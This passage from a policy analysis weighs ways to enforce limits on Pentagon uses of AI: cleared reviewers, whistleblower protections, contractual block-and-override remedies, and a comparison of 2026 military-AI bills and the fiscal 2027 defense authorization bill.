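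Cleared reviewers from outside the Pentagon would be more independent, but they would need instructions to check military uses of AI against the restriction itself, because a use restriction matters most when the use is legal. Italy's parliamentary committee could search spyware logs that Paragon could not, and it concluded that the surveillance of two activists was lawful. That did not settle whether the surveillance broke Paragon's contract.

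Reviewers also need money and staff. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate bill would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check autonomous weapons under realistic conditions. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

Whistleblowers exposed most of the known cybersecurity violations, so protecting them is one of the more promising fixes. MeriTalk describes a bill that would protect personnel who report AI misuse, safety concerns or civil liberties violations, and would let them report confidentially and anonymously. Existing protections mostly cover reports of illegality, abuse of authority or serious mismanagement. An analyst who reports a search that is legal but forbidden by contract might not be protected unless "misuse" in the bill includes breaches of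 contract.

Whistleblower protection also gives people less reason to come forward than the False Claims Act, which pays them a share of the money the government recovers. Reporting forbidden surveillance recovers no money to share. Congress could offer a fixed reward, but that might encourage weak accusations, and investigating them could disrupt secret operations. A protected channel to an inspector general, who would have to tell the developer whether a breach occurred, would cost less and reveal less about those operations.

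### Agreed damages and suspension rights

A developer that learns of a breach still needs a remedy. Damages fixed in the contract are a weak one, because a sum large enough to deter the Pentagon would probably be an unenforceable penalty. They might be useful if each payment required a written finding that the agency had broken the restriction, because officials would have to explain that finding to their superiors.

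A right to suspend service would be much stronger, but it would revive Michael's fear of a supplier disabling a model during an operation. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, such a right could also help the Pentagon justify a supply chain risk designation.

Both sides might accept a narrower right, under which the developer could block only the disputed use and leave the rest of the service running. If officials certified that the block endangered a current operation, they could override it for a few days while an arbitrator with a security clearance decided the dispute. The government would agree in advance that a block under this procedure was not a breach of contract or a reason for a designation.

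This compromise would let some forbidden uses go ahead, and officials might certify emergencies too readily. But the developer would get a decision in days instead of years. The compromise would work best when the developer runs the model. On a classified network, the Pentagon would have to apply the block itself, so the developer would again depend on the agency it had accused.

Neither remedy helps a developer that cannot get it into the contract, and a developer that insists on one can lose the sale to a competitor. Congress could solve that problem by applying the same limits to everyone.

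### Statutory limits and the fiscal 2027 defense bill

A law would do more to keep a limit in place than any fix to the contracts. Contracts bind only the parties that sign them, as Tillipman points out, and they are less durable than statutes and don't go through the same public debate. If Congress outlawed a use, every "any lawful use" clause would automatically exclude it, and no competitor could win business by allowing it. Michael called Anthropic a risk partly because it constrained the Pentagon "beyond what is in the law", and that objection would no longer apply to a developer that blocked the outlawed use.

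Senators introduced several bills on military AI in 2026. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares them with the House and Senate versions of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. The table lists the parts most relevant to enforcement.

| Bill | What it would add | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Bans on AI nuclear launches, domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous killing without appropriate human judgment | The defense secretary can waive the weapons ban |
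| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Documentation and audits of high-consequence uses | The Pentagon can delay telling Congress about some uses |
| HALO Act (Schiff) | A named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements | Little guidance on which records to keep |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly) | Retained records of targeting decisions | Little guidance on what they must contain |
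| Senate defense bill | Bans covering the same three areas as Slotkin's, with no waiver; targeting records; a repository of AI failures | Surveillance wording less specific than in rival bills |
| House defense bill | Reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities; an update to the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive | The Pentagon would write the new limits |

The records in these bills would mostly help investigators with malfunctions. The Senate's repository would cover failures, unintended behavior and near misses. It might never include a case in which a model correctly profiled a million Americans, because the model would not have malfunctioned.

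The weapons bans are also narrow. The Senate bill improves on the current directive by spelling out what human responsibility involves, including the ability to supervise a weapon and stop it. But the bans don't cover most AI tools that help choose targets, as Just Security notes. In a sworn declaration, a Pentagon official stated that a government version of Grok had contributed to strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about one target every three minutes. Many officers may have reviewed targets at the same time, but formal approval at that pace would not prove that anyone had exercised much judgment.

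The Pentagon responded to Slotkin's bill by saying that it already complies with the limits she wants. Newswav quotes a spokesman as saying that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, a law would change little for the Pentagon. But the spokesman's answer doesn't address the main dispute, which is over agencies analyzing purchased data about Americans. Current law appears to allow this practice, so a statute would need to cover it expressly, and the Senate text is less specific about surveillance than the competing proposals.

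A fixed ban also has a drawback, because an enemy's weapons might become too fast for human approval and Congress could take months to change the law. Slotkin's bill therefore allows a waiver in "extraordinary circumstances", but only if the weapon makes no more errors than a trained human would. That condition is sensible, but the Pentagon would measure the error rate itself. The bill is therefore weaker than the ban on killing without human authorization that the Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin describes in *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026).

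A statute would also need someone to enforce it. In Re Arkansas, written by a former CIA lawyer, supports new laws but warns that courts often avoid national security cases. Before an attack has happened, it may be unclear who has been harmed enough to sue, and judges may leave questions about war to the president and Congress. Enforcement would then depend mainly on Pentagon lawyers, inspectors general and Congress's control of funding. A developer that ran the model could still help by blocking the banned use.

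The same lawyer thought Republicans would resist limits on a Republican administration. The Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee has since accepted AI limits that largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which is some evidence against that view. The committee finished its work on the defense bill on June 10.

In the full Senate, an attempt to begin debate on the bill failed on July 14 despite a 50–46 majority in favor (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House passed its own version by 216 to 212 on July 22. In September, POGO (2026), a government watchdog group, said that negotiators from the two chambers might have to work from the Senate committee's text without a vote by the full Senate. On November 12, Democrats were still trying to remove an unrelated measure on cooperation with Israel (Ioanes,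 *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*, 2026).

Just Security expected a final vote in December or January and called it highly likely that some AI safeguards would become law. ARI, an AI policy advocacy group, criticized the House draft for failing to strengthen human control of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon will need Congress's permission to remove the Senate's bans if the negotiators keep them. If they keep only the House's instruction to update the directive, the Pentagon will keep writing the weapons rules that OpenAI's restriction depends on.
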